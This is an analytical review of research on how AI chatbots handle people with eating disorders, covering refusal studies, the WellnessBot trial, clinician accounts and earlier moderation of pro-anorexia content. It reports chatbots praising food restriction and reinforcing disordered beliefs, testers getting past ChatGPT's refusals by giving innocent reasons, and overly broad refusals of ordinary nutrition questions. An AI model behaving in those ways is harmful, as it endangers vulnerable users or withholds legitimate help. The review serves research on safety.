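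The prompts also differ. Pucci's were mostly short questions from people who named a diagnosis, while Wang's were forum posts, in which someone might describe a bad week before asking anything. A longer post gives a model more to respond to besides the request. Wang's team also instructed the models to be helpful, anticipate what the user might need and keep their replies short, whereas the models in Pucci's study got no instructions.

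Finally, the studies tested different generations of models. Developers may have trained newer models to decline more gently, which would reduce flat refusals without making the models more likely to provide a diet plan. Nobody has run one study's prompts on the other's models, so we can't tell how much each difference contributed. The different definitions of refusal could plausibly explain most of the gap, because one study counts a caring decline as a refusal and the other doesn't.

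### Closed assistants and long conversations

Both studies are direct evidence of how these models behave when someone downloads and runs them at home. They are much weaker evidence about ChatGPT, Claude or the Gemini app, which add hidden instructions, may check replies separately, and may have access to the user's age or earlier chats. These additions don't always help. In CCDH's 2025 audit, the ChatGPT app gave harmful answers to more of the prompts than the model did on its own.

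Yim and colleagues asked models including GPT and Gemini to reply to Reddit posts as peer supporters. According to Wang's summary, a clinical review found that some replies reinforced disordered behaviour or missed emotional cues. But the study didn't vary who was asking, so it can't show whether closed models' responses also depend on disclosure.

Mpathic's role-plays are closer to real use of the mainstream assistants. For its eating disorder benchmark, mPACT-ED, clinicians write conversations of several turns, with signs of illness that range from faint to obvious. Other clinicians then grade whether the model notices the risk, interprets it correctly and responds well, and failures in the more dangerous conversations count for more. mpathic's *New AI Benchmarking Reveals Leading AI Chatbots* (2026), a press release, reports that every model, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, did worse on eating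 disorders than on suicide, both overall and in avoiding harmful replies.

The release names the leading models on suicide but gives no scores for eating disorders, so it doesn't show how large the gap was or which assistant did best. The company also works for several of the AI developers whose models it may test. It says it applies the same standards to all of them, and a finding that every model did badly doesn't obviously favour any client. The result fits Wang's finding that open-weight models often miss subtle signs of an eating disorder.

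Danielle Schlosser, a psychologist and co-founder of the company, told Axios that the quality of chatbots' advice tends to fall as a conversation goes on. This may be because users can push back after a refusal, and because software may drop an early mention of anorexia once the chat gets too long, along with any caution that mention had produced. But a long chat also provides more evidence that a model could use to detect a problem. A week of questions about every meal from someone who never wants to eat more reveals much more than one question about a light dinner.

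Such chats are difficult to simulate. In a pilot by Wang and colleagues, the simulated users steered the conversation away from the original question, so the researchers could not separate the effect of the profile from that of the drift. They recommend following real people over time, with ethical approval.

Neither experiment tested a coach persona. Pucci's models were given no persona, and Wang's were told to be thoughtful and truthful, which is close to the opposite of a coach's instructions. A user who tells a coach that she has anorexia might trigger the caution that both teams observed, but the coach's description might equally lead the model to treat her illness as the reason she came. A researcher could test this fairly simply by asking the same model the same questions with and without a coach's description, and with and without a stated disorder.

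## Accounts from clinicians and from people with eating disorders

Pucci's and Wang's teams graded chatbot replies that, as far as their papers show, nobody with an eating disorder had read. Clinicians, and patients who have used a chatbot for a while, can describe some of what happens when people with eating disorders read such replies. Much of the harm they describe comes from polite, ordinary conversations with nothing obvious to refuse.

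### Seven kinds of harm

For *From Symptoms to Systems* (2025), Amy Winecoff of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American policy group, and Kevin Klyman of Stanford University asked 15 specialists which uses of generative AI seemed risky for people with eating disorders. Eleven of the specialists were clinicians or academics. The others were a dietitian, an activist, and one current and one former Graphika employee. The current employee, McAweeney, co-wrote *Character Flaws*, so her account of pro-anorexia communities doesn't independently confirm that report.

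Each interview lasted 30 to 60 minutes. Winecoff labelled passages in the transcripts with terms from existing research, such as restriction and thinspiration, and invented new ones where the research had none. One new label was for a chatbot that joins in with a user's brooding. She and Klyman then grouped the labels into seven categories and asked the specialists to check their quotes and comment on the draft.

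| Category | Example | Would a filter for explicit requests catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Generalised diet and health advice | A standard healthy-eating plan | No |
| Encouraging disordered behaviour | Advice on dangerous ways to lose weight | Usually, if the user states the aim |
| Helping to conceal symptoms | Advice on hiding restriction from family | Usually, unless the user gives an innocent reason |
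| Creating thinspiration | Idealised bodies, or a glamorous account of a day's eating | Sometimes |
| Reinforcing negative beliefs about oneself | Agreeing with a user who calls herself a failure | No |
| Promoting excessive focus on the body | A relaxation exercise that draws attention to the stomach | No |
| Perpetuating narrow views of eating disorders | Showing only thin, young white women as patients | No |

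The last column is inferred from the paper's descriptions, because Winecoff and Klyman did not test a filter. They do give a real example of the problem, the first AI safety benchmark from MLCommons, an industry group. It had an eating disorder category but explicitly left out dieting advice and negative body image, both known risk factors. A model could therefore do well on the benchmark and still fail in several of these seven ways.

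Negative beliefs are probably the hardest to catch. They have no particular topic, and each message may look harmless while the effect builds over a long conversation. The clinicians who advised Pucci and colleagues gave two remarks that a model would need to tell apart, one from someone who stayed in because she was sad and one from someone who stayed in to punish herself for eating. Tracking a user's mood over weeks might help, but Winecoff and Klyman point out that software is bad at reading emotions and that tracking them would require a company to store more private data.

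The researchers started from the observation that existing safety tests concentrate on explicit content and seem to neglect the subtler influences that worry clinicians, so they were likely to find subtle harms. They also began by recruiting people they knew, and some of the specialists knew so little about AI that the interviewers explained it or asked about social media instead. The categories are a well-informed list of things to look for, and Wang's team later used them to score replies, but we can't tell from them how often any of these things happens.

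They would also make a poor list of things to refuse, because an assistant that avoided all seven could hardly discuss exercise, estimate the calories in a meal or guide a meditation. Brittany Matheson, a psychologist at Stanford, told the researchers that a doughnut might be a bad breakfast for someone with diabetes and the healthiest choice for someone with anorexia. The specialists disagreed about whether weight-loss advice ever does more good than harm.

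### People in recovery

The fullest account from users comes from *Private Yet Social* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2024), in which a South Korean team gave 26 women with eating disorders a chatbot called WellnessBot for ten days and then interviewed them. The team recruited the women through online support communities and paid each about $75. Half had a formal diagnosis, and the rest had identified the disorder themselves. Sixteen had bulimia, six had binge eating disorder and only four had anorexia.

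WellnessBot ran on a version of GPT-4 from November 2023, with instructions to act as a supportive mentor for people with eating disorders. Each woman first wrote a plan that listed her goals, triggers, early warning signs and coping strategies. When a message seemed to contain a trigger, the software included coping strategies from her plan in its reply. It could also search her earlier chats, and on most evenings it sent a message to check on her recovery. The women sent 1,477 messages, or about six each per day.

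Of the 25 who answered a final question about the chatbot, 20 rated it helpful or very helpful. Twenty-two wanted to keep using chatbots of this kind. They liked being able to talk at any hour without being judged or having to think about the listener's feelings. One woman with anorexia said that, unlike an online community, WellnessBot kept the focus on her and gave her nobody to compare herself with. Clinicians described the same problem to Winecoff and Klyman, saying they sometimes avoid group therapy for adolescents because patients may compete to be the sickest. Patients can't compete in this way with an ordinary chatbot, which has no illness, but the "buddy" characters that Graphika found claimed to have one.

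Another woman with anorexia said that WellnessBot had suggested talking to her husband. When she did, he offered to help and looked into hospitals. They went through the chats together, and she decided to eat more next time. But when she told WellnessBot how stressful it was to stop herself from eating more snacks, it praised her for holding back.

WellnessBot gave that reply without a jailbreak. It also congratulated a woman on losing weight, recommended a snack because it was low in calories, and told someone that everything she had eaten that morning was nutritious except a cookie. It described "extreme hunger", which some people experience after severe restriction, as a treatment strategy. One participant had identified family conflict as the root of her disorder. When she said angrily that resolving it no longer mattered, WellnessBot agreed with her.

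In the controlled experiments, models became more cautious when the user mentioned an eating disorder. But WellnessBot endorsed restriction even though its instructions stated that its users had eating disorders. Disclosure evidently does not guarantee a safe reply, at least from a model of that age. The instruction to be supportive may have made the replies worse, because an encouraging chatbot will praise something the user reports, and in this group that is often a symptom.

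Choi and colleagues had warned the women that the chatbot might give harmful advice, but none of the women questioned its replies or reported any harm from it. Some trusted it because they knew that AI learns from a lot of data and assumed the data was sound. Users' satisfaction is therefore a poor test of safety here. However, the researchers decided for themselves which replies were harmful, didn't report how many there were, and didn't show that any of them changed what a woman ate.

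They did measure how the women saw their illness, using a short questionnaire. After ten days, the women's scores had fallen (p = 0.02), which the team takes to mean that they found the illness less severe and felt more in control of it. On individual questions, the women had more confidence in treatment (p = 0.02) and were less concerned about their condition (reported as p = 0.05). With eight rated questions, one or two results like these could easily be chance, and the study had no comparison group.

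The drop in concern is hard to interpret. It might be relief, but not taking the illness seriously is one of the signs of anorexia, so for the four women who had it, worrying less could be a setback. The team doesn't report whether symptoms changed.

People in recovery may well ask an online community instead of a chatbot. Yim and colleagues compared the two by collecting 22,359 human replies to posts in Reddit's eating disorder communities and having GPT, Gemini, Llama and Mistral answer the same posts as peer supporters. The chatbots' replies were generally longer and more polite, but also more repetitive and less creative. Their empathy varied by model.

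Clinicians then read 100 of the AI replies, fewer than 1% of the roughly 14,500 that the models wrote. They found harmful content from all four models, including encouragement of eating disorder behaviour and a bias towards losing weight. Because the clinicians reviewed only AI replies, their findings can't show whether a chatbot is more dangerous than the strangers who would otherwise have answered. Members of these communities sometimes give one another harmful advice, so their replies might not have been any safer.

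### People who want to restrict

Some of the women who volunteered for WellnessBot, a recovery chatbot, wanted to restrict their eating. One gave losing weight as a goal in her plan, and another wanted to live healthily by eating small portions. The researchers read every plan and asked for changes, so WellnessBot never worked from those goals. Without that check, it might have asked one of these women in its evening message how her weight loss was going. An assistant that remembers a user's goals could ask the same kind of question, since no researcher reads the goals first.

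This makes it hard to sort people into those who want to recover and those who want to stay ill. Winecoff and Klyman instead distinguish between ways of using a chatbot. Sometimes a user deliberately turns it into a tool for the disorder, for example by giving it a coach persona. At other times the user asks for something ordinary, and her illness makes the answer harmful. Refusals were designed mainly for deliberate misuse, but the woman whose self-control WellnessBot praised hadn't asked it for anything.

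The specialists also thought that the privacy Choi's participants valued could make it easier to ask for help with hiding symptoms. Someone too ashamed to ask in a forum may be willing to ask a chatbot. Nandini Datta, a clinical instructor at Stanford, suggested that young people who use AI to find dangerous ways of restricting may become ill faster than those who don't. Her prediction is reasonable and informed by her knowledge of the illness, but she wasn't reporting a measured effect.

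The specialists had different ideas about what a chatbot should do instead. Savannah Erwin, a psychologist at the University of North Carolina, said clinicians try not to argue logically with an eating disorder. If a patient asks why she needs to eat so much, they might respond to her uncertainty about food and ask what nourishing herself would mean to her. Richard Lopez, a psychologist at Worcester Polytechnic Institute, wanted the tool to stop working when a young person is venting in a spiral of negative thoughts.

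Both suggestions make sense, but they could easily conflict, because someone asking for a stricter diet is often also venting. Stopping would end the brooding, but it might feel like another rejection to a user who came because she had nobody else to talk to. Erwin's approach keeps her talking, but a clinician who uses it can see the patient's face and knows her history. Neither suggestion came with a test on chatbot users.

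First-person accounts are scarcest from this group. Choi's participants used a chatbot built for recovery, Yim's team studied old Reddit posts, and Winecoff and Klyman chose not to recruit people as patients, partly because discussing such chats might upset them. None of these researchers asked anyone what it was like to use a coach persona or to have an assistant refuse a request. The closest accounts come from Ofcom's interviewees, but they weren't about coaches either.

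### People who don't know they are ill

Some people restrict dangerously without thinking of it as an illness, often because they don't look the way they expect someone with anorexia to look. Sharon Maxwell, the activist among the 15 specialists, said that being advised to lose weight had let her go undiagnosed and untreated for 19 years, until she almost died. Most of those years must have come before chatbots, so the advice presumably came from people. She argued that an assistant will repeat the mistake if it encourages weight loss in someone who is restricting severely but isn't thin.

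Someone who doesn't know she has an eating disorder will not disclose it or look for a jailbreak. She may ask for a diet, and a flat refusal would probably puzzle her. She needs somebody to notice the disorder and tell her about it.

Chatbots seem able to recognise an eating disorder from a written case description. *The Potential for Large Language Models in Eating Disorder Care*, a 2026 review, cites a study by Linardon and Messer in which ChatGPT did this, and recommended suitable treatment, more consistently than clinicians or members of the public. Wang, however, found that models often failed to act on signs of illness in forum posts. An eating disorder is probably easier to spot when a model is given all the symptoms together and asked what is wrong than when a user mentions one symptom, perhaps proudly, and asks for a recipe for a lighter dinner.

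A developer could therefore partly address the problem by having the model check, before it answers, whether the conversation so far suggests anorexia. This would produce false alarms, since far more people ask about dieting than have anorexia.

Frank information can also help people who know their diagnosis but not how much harm the illness is doing. One of Choi's participants had thought of bingeing and vomiting as just a way to relieve stress, and at first had no intention of stopping. She asked WellnessBot how vomiting affected the mind, which a model that refused every question about purging would not have answered. WellnessBot explained that the habit could become secretive and leave her isolated, and she recognised herself in the description. She later told the researchers that the conversations had made her more aware and watchful.

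### What clinicians report about their patients

Clinicians have also described patients whose chatbot use worried them. The largest set of cases comes from Denmark, where Søren Dinesen Østergaard, a psychiatrist at Aarhus University Hospital, and his colleagues analysed the health records of nearly 54,000 people with mental illness. Newsmax's *Study* (2026) reports that they found dozens of patients who had been harmed by using a chatbot. Chatbots had enabled calorie counting among those with eating disorders. Other patients had used chatbots in ways that might help, such as to understand their symptoms or feel less lonely.

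The dozens of cases among 54,000 patients can't be treated as a rate, because the records don't show how many patients used a chatbot, and a case could appear only if the patient mentioned it and a clinician wrote it down. Østergaard thinks far more cases went undetected, but he acknowledges that it is difficult to prove a chatbot caused the harm. People with eating disorders counted calories with apps and notebooks long before chatbots existed, so some of these patients may only have switched from those to a chatbot.

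Doctors who specialise in eating disorders are increasingly tired of harmful AI advice that undermines their work, according to Omni's *Läkare*, a Swedish summary of the July 2026 Wall Street Journal article *How AI Advice Is Undermining Eating-Disorder Therapy*. The summary mentions people listing what they eat, an ordinary use that a filter might not flag. If a dietitian has spent months trying to get a patient to eat without counting, a chatbot that adds up her meals could undo some of that work even if all its information is accurate.

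Treatment providers have made similar claims. Castle Craig's *AI tools are reinforcing eating disorder behaviours in vulnerable women* is a press release from a provider calling for clinical oversight of AI platforms. It gives no patient numbers, and a company that sells treatment benefits if people believe chatbots are a dangerous substitute. Castle Craig's clinicians may still be right about the patients they see.

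All these reports probably contain too many bad outcomes, because a patient who got a sensible answer from a chatbot and came to no harm has little reason to tell her doctor. They also miss people who never see a clinician, which is most people with eating disorders. These two biases work in opposite directions, and nobody knows which is larger.

### The missing outcome data

No one seems to have measured whether coach personas make anorexia worse, or estimated how many patients use them. Clinicians could begin to estimate the number fairly easily by asking new patients about chatbots, including chatbot characters, as they might ask about diet apps or social media. Some patients would lie, as they do about food, but a rough estimate would still be useful.

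The effect is much harder to measure, and existing surveys show only correlations. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* cites a study of 600 students in Pakistan in which those exposed to more AI-generated content had lower self-esteem and were less satisfied with their bodies. It also cites a Mexican study that linked more use of generative AI to lower body satisfaction. Neither result is about chatbot coaches, and young people who dislike their bodies may seek out more of this content.

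*The Effectiveness of a Chatbot Single-Session Intervention for People on Waitlists* reports a randomised trial of a scripted support chatbot, but no ethics committee would let researchers assign people with anorexia to a chatbot coach that insults them for eating. Researchers would instead have to follow people who had chosen such a coach, and know how ill each person was beforehand. Otherwise the coaches could look harmful only because sicker people choose them.

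Character.AI ended open-ended chat for under-18s in November 2025, which might offer another way to test whether chatbot coaches cause harm. If coaches on the platform had been doing serious damage, teenagers' symptoms should have improved afterwards compared with those of young adults, who could still use the chat. But too few patients may have used a coach for the change to be visible in hospital admissions, and many teenagers may have kept their access by lying about their age.

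## Evidence from earlier moderation of pro-anorexia content

Nobody seems to have tracked what people with eating disorders do after a chatbot refuses them. But internet companies have restricted pro-anorexia content since 2001, and researchers have studied what the people who posted it did next. Many of them argue that people whose posts or forums are banned disguise their posts or move elsewhere, and become more isolated and harder to help (the displacement argument). If the same is true of chatbots, stricter refusals could send people to something worse.

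### Early bans and the French web

AOL and Yahoo banned pro-anorexia sites in 2001 and 2002, when nearly all of them were in English. In February 2012, Tumblr announced a ban after a press exposé of its thinspiration blogs, and Pinterest and Instagram had announced restrictions by May. The French sociologist Antonio Casilli soon warned of a "toothpaste tube effect", in which suppressing content on one part of the web pushes it to another. His blog post *Banning pro-ana websites?*, quoted in Boing Boing's *Net censorship and pro-ana* (2012), reported that bloggers banned from Tumblr were already regrouping on Pinterest.

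Casilli, Pailler and Tubaro (2013), in *Online networks of eating-disorder websites*, provided some data for this argument. They mapped the links between French pro-eating-disorder sites in March 2010 and again in March 2012. The number of sites rose slightly, from 559 to 593, but only 296 appeared in both maps. Many of the surviving sites had openly pro-eating-disorder names. The surviving sites had more links than other sites, mostly within their own cluster, and fewer of them connected one cluster to another. Casilli and colleagues concluded that a health campaign would now spread less easily through the network, and that censorship was bad news for doctors and families.

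The maps show that this part of the web survived years of official disapproval. They are much weaker evidence that censorship made it more insular. The second map was made within weeks of Tumblr's announcement, too early to show much effect from it, and the software worked poorly on social networks. Personal blogs also appear and disappear without any ban. The researchers would have needed a comparison, such as French blogs on an uncontroversial subject, to separate the effect of censorship from ordinary turnover.

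### Instagram's restricted hashtags

Instagram blocked searches for some pro-eating-disorder hashtags and put warnings on others. In *Instagram Content Moderation and Lexical Variation in Pro-Eating Disorder Communities*, Chancellor, Pater and colleagues (2016) studied what followed, using 2.5 million posts from 2011 to 2014. They found an average of about 40 altered spellings for each of 17 restricted tags, and the alterations became more complex over time.

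Posts with the altered tags attracted 15% to 30% more likes and comments than posts with the originals. In Georgia Tech's *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn’t Help* (2016), Stevie Chancellor attributes this to searches now bringing up several versions of a term, which gave people more to look at. Posts with altered tags also mentioned self-harm, isolation and suicidal thoughts more often than the wider community's posts.

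The study can't establish that banning words "makes it worse", a claim in the full headline of Georgia Tech's article. Altering a tag takes some effort, and the people who bother are probably the most committed. Suppose 100 people use a tag and 20 of them post about self-harm. If a restriction leads 60 of the others to stop posting, the share who post about self-harm rises from 20% to 50%, even though nobody has become more ill. Engagement per post could rise for the same reason.

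Severity may also have been rising anyway. *The romanticisation of mental health problems in adolescents and its implications*, a review, describes a study by Chancellor's group in which people who posted pro-eating-disorder content on Instagram showed signs of more severe mental illness over time. In another of the group's studies, removed posts were linked to a higher risk of self-harm and suicide. If that link holds, removals tend to affect the people who most need help.

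Stewart, Chancellor and colleagues (2017) studied more than two million Instagram posts from the same kind of community and treated altered spelling as a way for members to show that they belong. The alterations grew more frequent and moved further from the original words, and newcomers drove much of the change. A restriction may have started the practice, but members seem to have had reasons besides evasion to continue it.

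Chancellor suggested leaving the tags searchable but showing anyone who selected a tag links to organisations that offer help. Instagram could also have suggested recovery-related terms in the search box instead of similar tags. Her team's data did not include a test of either idea.

### Stricter and laxer platforms

The strongest evidence that moderation helps comes from *Safe Spaces or Toxic Places?* (Lerman, Chu and colleagues, 2024), which compares X, Reddit and TikTok. It extends the University of Southern California team's work on X, discussed earlier, to the other two platforms. The team released the paper as a preprint in 2024, and *EPJ Data Science* published it in July 2025.

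| Platform | Data | Moderation | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter (now X) | 2.6 million posts, October 2022 to March 2023 | Lax, with a well-known pro-anorexia term still searchable | Pro-anorexia groups that mostly reposted one another |
| Reddit | About 178,000 submissions to 46 forums, 2019 to 2023 | Banned pro-eating-disorder forums in 2018 and relies on volunteer moderators | Eating disorder forums linked to fitness, diet and mental health forums |
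| TikTok | 14,816 videos, up to April 2023 | Blocks some searches and shows mental health resources instead | Eating disorder tags linked to recovery and body positivity |

On Twitter, several large clusters of users who reposted one another promoted eating disorders, including one with many posts in Spanish and another with many in Portuguese. Their hashtags were closely grouped with tags that glorify self-harm and suicide. On TikTok, even misspelled tags that seemed designed to evade moderation led to videos about recovery.

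People still appeared to get support from these communities under moderation. On both Twitter and Reddit, posts about eating disorders expressed more sadness, fear and anger than posts on other subjects, while the replies showed more joy and love. Lerman and colleagues conclude that good moderation can reduce harmful content while preserving emotional support. They also cite research in which moderated mental health discussions had more participation, greater civility and better emotional outcomes.

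But the team compared different platforms instead of following one platform before and after a policy change. Their Reddit data begin after the 2018 bans, so they could be expected to find less pro-anorexia content there. They would have found much the same if the banned members had all moved to Twitter, so the team can't tell from these data whether moderation stops people from posting such content or moves them to another platform.

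The measurements differed too. The Twitter map shows which users reposted each other, while the Reddit map shows which forums mentioned each other. A forum can be well connected even if many of its members never use another forum.

The researchers read the descriptions and comments on TikTok but did not watch the videos. A recovery label is a poor guarantee that a post is harmless. *Blurring the Boundaries*, a study of TikTok posts labelled as recovery content, found that half contained elements that could reinforce an eating disorder. According to *Visions of recovery*, pro-eating-disorder content remains easy to find on TikTok under altered hashtags.

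Moderation may still do good even if it only moves people elsewhere, because fewer newcomers will come across their posts. Lerman and colleagues found pro-anorexia hashtags on Twitter alongside ordinary dieting hashtags, so someone looking for weight-loss advice could reach them easily. *Extreme Overvalued Beliefs* cites a Stanford survey, sent to 698 families and answered by 76 patients aged 10 to 22. Of those patients, 27 (35.5%) had visited pro-eating-disorder sites, and 26 of the 27 (96%) said they had learned new techniques for losing weight or purging there. This is a small sample of people who were already patients, and they may not have used the techniques they learned. Still, almost any reduction in what newcomers see seems worthwhile.

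### What moderated users lost

*Conformity of Eating Disorders through Content Moderation* (Feuston, Taylor and Piper, 2020) provides direct evidence that Reddit's forum bans in November 2018 displaced some members. The researchers were observing Reddit at the time and saw a number of members join other social media and online communities. They don't report how many members moved and how many stopped.

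They also interviewed 20 adults with eating disorders who had lost posts, accounts or communities to moderation. One participant, Andrea, had used her posts as a diary. When she reread them early in her recovery, she saw that she was having fewer obsessive thoughts. Another, Grace, posted a selfie about trying to regain weight, but Instagram removed it because she looked too thin. She felt "unworthy to be seen". An image of recovery can look just like thinspiration, and the moderator evidently did not distinguish between them.

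Another participant, Dani, ran a blog about her eating disorder and avoided giving tips. After Tumblr deleted it, she made a new account and found other communities, but she talked less because she feared another ban. She still reads other people's posts about eating disorders but now gets less support. Tumblr might count the outcome as a success, since other users see fewer such posts.

Feuston's team recruited people because they had been moderated, so anyone who was glad to lose access to a forum, or who never found one because of a ban, was unlikely to take part. The interviews show that moderation does some harm, but they can't show whether the harm outweighs the benefits.

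### Training a model to speak for a community

Members of the same California team also trained language models on the Twitter posts. In *Improving and Assessing the Fidelity of Large Language Models Alignment*, Chu, He and colleagues (2024) wanted to measure a community's attitudes without a questionnaire, because they considered giving one to members impractical and possibly unethical. They sorted the posts into six communities, including a pro-eating-disorder group, a group critical of eating disorder culture and a keto diet group.

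For each community, the researchers took up to 10,000 posts and paired each one with an instruction, such as a request to write a tweet. They mixed these pairs with 52,000 general examples, so that the model would still follow other instructions, and used them to train a copy of Llama 3, an open-weight model. The trained models then wrote posts on 27 topics. For comparison, a copy without this training wrote posts with 250 of the community's posts in its prompt.

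An annotator who knew these communities compared 300 pairs of posts, one from a trained model and one from an untrained model, and chose the trained model's post as the better match in 248. But the trained models did worse in some tests. On one measure of similarity in meaning, posts from the model trained for the weight-loss drug community were further from the real posts than the untrained model's were.

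The team then asked each trained model questions from a standard eating disorder screener 50 times and took the most common answers. The pro-eating-disorder model scored 45.0 for concern about weight and shape, compared with 33.3 for the keto model and 13.3 for the critics' model. The pro-eating-disorder and keto models also met all three other criteria for high risk.

David Chu told Lee that if such a model produces harmful content, researchers can directly infer that the community is unsafe. That inference is too strong, because people post on Twitter for an audience and may exaggerate or joke. Fifty answers from one model also can't replace answers from 50 members, and nobody gave members the screener to check. The ranking is more believable than the scores, because the team trained every model in the same way and the critics' model came out at low risk. But even a correct ranking would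 describe what each group posts, which may not reflect how ill its members are.

The training took about three hours on four data-centre graphics chips, which would probably cost tens of dollars to rent. A determined person with some technical skill could therefore train an open-weight model to write like a pro-anorexia community. Chu and colleagues recognised the danger and said they would release their code only to researchers who requested it for a legitimate purpose. Taking down posts would not prevent such training, since 10,000 posts is less than half a percent of what the team collected in six months.

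Chu's team trained models to write short posts, whereas a coach must hold a conversation. They did not build a coach or test whether training had weakened the models' refusals. Most people who want a coach need only give a model a character description, so training matters mainly when the model refuses to play the character.

### Does the displacement argument apply to refusals?

The clearest benefit of moderating pro-anorexia content is that newcomers see less of it. Chatbot refusals mostly lack this benefit because each one ends a single request in a private chat, whereas banning a hashtag or forum affects everyone who would have read the posts. Refusals may still reduce what newcomers see somewhat, because members have posted chatbots' diet plans for others to copy and a refused request leaves nothing to post. Character.AI's deletion of public coach bots is closer to a forum ban, since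 other people could have found those bots.

Refusals and content removal also do different kinds of harm. Dani lost her blog and Andrea could have lost her diary in the same way, but a refusal deletes nothing and separates nobody from friends. It could still hurt someone who has just told a chatbot about her anorexia and finds that it won't suggest a meal. One of Feuston's participants said that losing her account felt like being punished when she had done nothing wrong, and a refusal might feel much the same. That comparison is plausible, but none of these researchers asked anyone about refusals. Losing a companion character after months of daily chat would be more like losing a community.

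Evasion carries over from hashtags to chatbots. Instagram users altered the spelling of tags, and the Center for Countering Digital Hate's testers got past ChatGPT's refusals by giving an innocent reason for their requests. Rewording a prompt is easier than inventing a hashtag because it works even for someone who has never spoken to another member of the community, whereas a new tag is useful only once other people know it. For the same reason, rewording is less likely to create the kind of solidarity that Stewart and colleagues describe.

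Members can share a prompt that works, but it may stop working when the developer updates the model. An update can affect thousands of wordings that nobody has listed, while a block on a hashtag affects only that tag. Shared workarounds should therefore be less durable than altered spellings. But updates don't always help. In the rerun of the Center's prompts, GPT-5.1 gave harmful answers more often than GPT-5. A workaround for a downloaded open-weight model will keep working as long as someone keeps the file.

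It is still unclear whether refusals send people elsewhere. Switching chatbots is easier than switching social networks because there are no friends to bring along, so displacement might be more common. But someone who is ambivalent about restricting may take a refusal as a reason to stop for the night. The studies of social media can't settle this, because their data mostly cover people who kept posting and omit anyone who gave up after a ban.

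The idea that refusals make people more extreme has even less support. The argument about social media is that a ban leaves committed members talking mainly to one another. An assistant's refusal doesn't change who is in a group, so it could make people more extreme in this way only if it led them to pro-anorexia forums or coach personas, and nobody has shown that it does.

A developer could study part of this by comparing what users do before and after an update that makes refusals stricter. Its records would show who reworded the request and who stopped asking, but not who opened a rival's chatbot. To learn that, researchers would need volunteers to share records of their use of several services.

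## Refusal compared with other ways of responding

Besides making refusals stricter, a developer can have a model withhold a diet plan but still respond to the person who asked for it, or supply the plan with a warning. The controlled experiments don't show which reply is best for the user, because a refusal was almost certain to pass the safety rating that Pucci and colleagues used, and Wang and colleagues left flat refusals out of their safety score.

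### Four replies to one message

Suppose someone tells a mainstream assistant that she ate too much this week, hates herself for it, and wants a very strict diet to get back in control. Three different people could send this message. One has anorexia and is determined to restrict. Another is in recovery and has had a bad week. The third has been restricting for months and thinks of it as dieting.

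In a flat refusal, the assistant tells her only that it can't help with that. In a partial refusal, it warns her that strict diets can be dangerous and suggests seeing a doctor, but then gives her the diet. In a tailored decline, it says it won't write a strict diet, responds to her distress about the week, and offers other help, such as planning an ordinary next meal or deciding whom to tell. In a harm-reduction reply, it also withholds the diet but doesn't try to change her mind about restricting. It names signs that she needs urgent medical care, such as fainting, chest pain, an irregular heartbeat or confusion, and explains where to get it.

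| Reply | Determined to restrict | In recovery | Unaware of being ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat refusal | No diet, and a reason to reword the request | No diet, but no help with the urge | No diet and no explanation |
| Partial refusal | The diet, with a warning she can skip | A diet that could start a relapse | A diet that seems to have expert approval |
| Tailored decline | No diet, and perhaps a conversation | Support while she is wavering | A hint that something may be wrong |
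| Harm-reduction reply | Information that might get her to a hospital in time | Little, unless she has symptoms | A danger she may not have known about |

These entries are predictions based on what clinicians and patients have described. Nobody seems to have given the four replies to comparable users and tracked how those users did afterwards.

The partial refusal looks worst for all three people because it gives each of them the diet. It avoids rejecting her, but a tailored decline can do that too.

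For a determined user, a flat refusal and a tailored decline are fairly similar. She gets no diet from either, and she can rephrase her request after both. The tailored decline may be slightly easier to get around, because it continues the conversation and gives her reasons to argue with. A model that explains at length why a certain kind of diet is dangerous may also end up describing the diet. Wang's team graded replies by their likely effect on a vulnerable user instead of their tone or stated purpose, and a developer would need the same rule to tell a tailored decline from a politely worded partial refusal.

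The choice matters most for the person in recovery, who may have written because she wanted someone to talk her out of it. It also matters for the person who doesn't know she is ill. The assistant can't diagnose her from one message, but it can say that hating oneself after eating is worth discussing with a doctor. Some ordinary dieters will get the same suggestion and find it annoying. That seems acceptable if the reply is short and the assistant makes the suggestion only when a message shows some sign of distress.

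The harm-reduction reply lists danger signs, and someone who has none of them may conclude that she can safely carry on, although a disturbed heart rhythm can kill without warning. The reply would have to say plainly that feeling well does not mean she is safe. Another reader might treat having the signs as proof of being "ill enough", because members of these communities often compare themselves with people who are sicker.

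### The case for firm refusal

The argument for refusing is that a severely restrictive diet plan could contribute to the death of someone with anorexia, and the assistant usually can't tell whether it is talking to such a person. Hardly anyone loses much by going without the plan, because an adult with a medical reason for a very restrictive diet should have a clinician supervising it. If all of this is true, the assistant should withhold such plans from everyone, even though many people who ask are not ill.

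The danger of the illness is well established, although nobody has measured how much a chatbot's plan adds to it. Wang's results support the claim about recognition. The argument is limited by its claim that refusal withholds little of use. This is true for extreme diets and advice on hiding symptoms from a doctor, but not for ordinary questions about dinner, exercise or nutrition, where refusal deprives many people of useful help, including people with anorexia who are trying to eat.

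So the argument supports firmly refusing a short list of things. The refusal doesn't have to be curt, because a tailored refusal withholds the same plan as a curt one.

### Availability elsewhere

Refusing to provide dieting tips may make a difference even though pro-anorexia sites have published them for decades. Someone who both wants and doesn't want to restrict may give up if the diet takes an hour to find. Opponents of refusal can point out that a determined person will find the same material on a website, but many people with anorexia are not that determined all the time.

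Unlike a web page, a chatbot can fit a diet to a user's body and routine, answer her doubts, revise the plan when she struggles with it, and ask her the next day whether she kept to it.

Other people could already do most of what a chatbot coach does. Human "Ana coaches" gave personal instructions long before language models, and forum members answer each other's questions. The chatbot is probably more constant. A human coach sleeps, loses interest or becomes frightened for the person, while a coach persona continues unless the underlying model's safeguards interrupt it. It is reasonable to suspect that this causes extra harm, but the suspicion is untested.

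If the main danger of a chatbot coach is its constant presence, refusing to supervise weeks of food restriction is a better safeguard than refusing to give individual facts. A user can't easily replace that supervision, but she can read a food's energy content on the packet, so withholding it achieves almost nothing.

### Refusal and isolation

Another objection is that refusals isolate people who are already lonely. On this account, someone who restricts food has few people to confide in, takes the refusal as one more rejection, and turns to a pro-anorexia forum or a chatbot coach.

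The loneliness of people in pro-anorexia communities is well documented, and it is plausible that they feel rejected when a chatbot refuses them. The claim that they then move somewhere worse has the least support, because the evidence on displacement comes from social media rather than chatbots.

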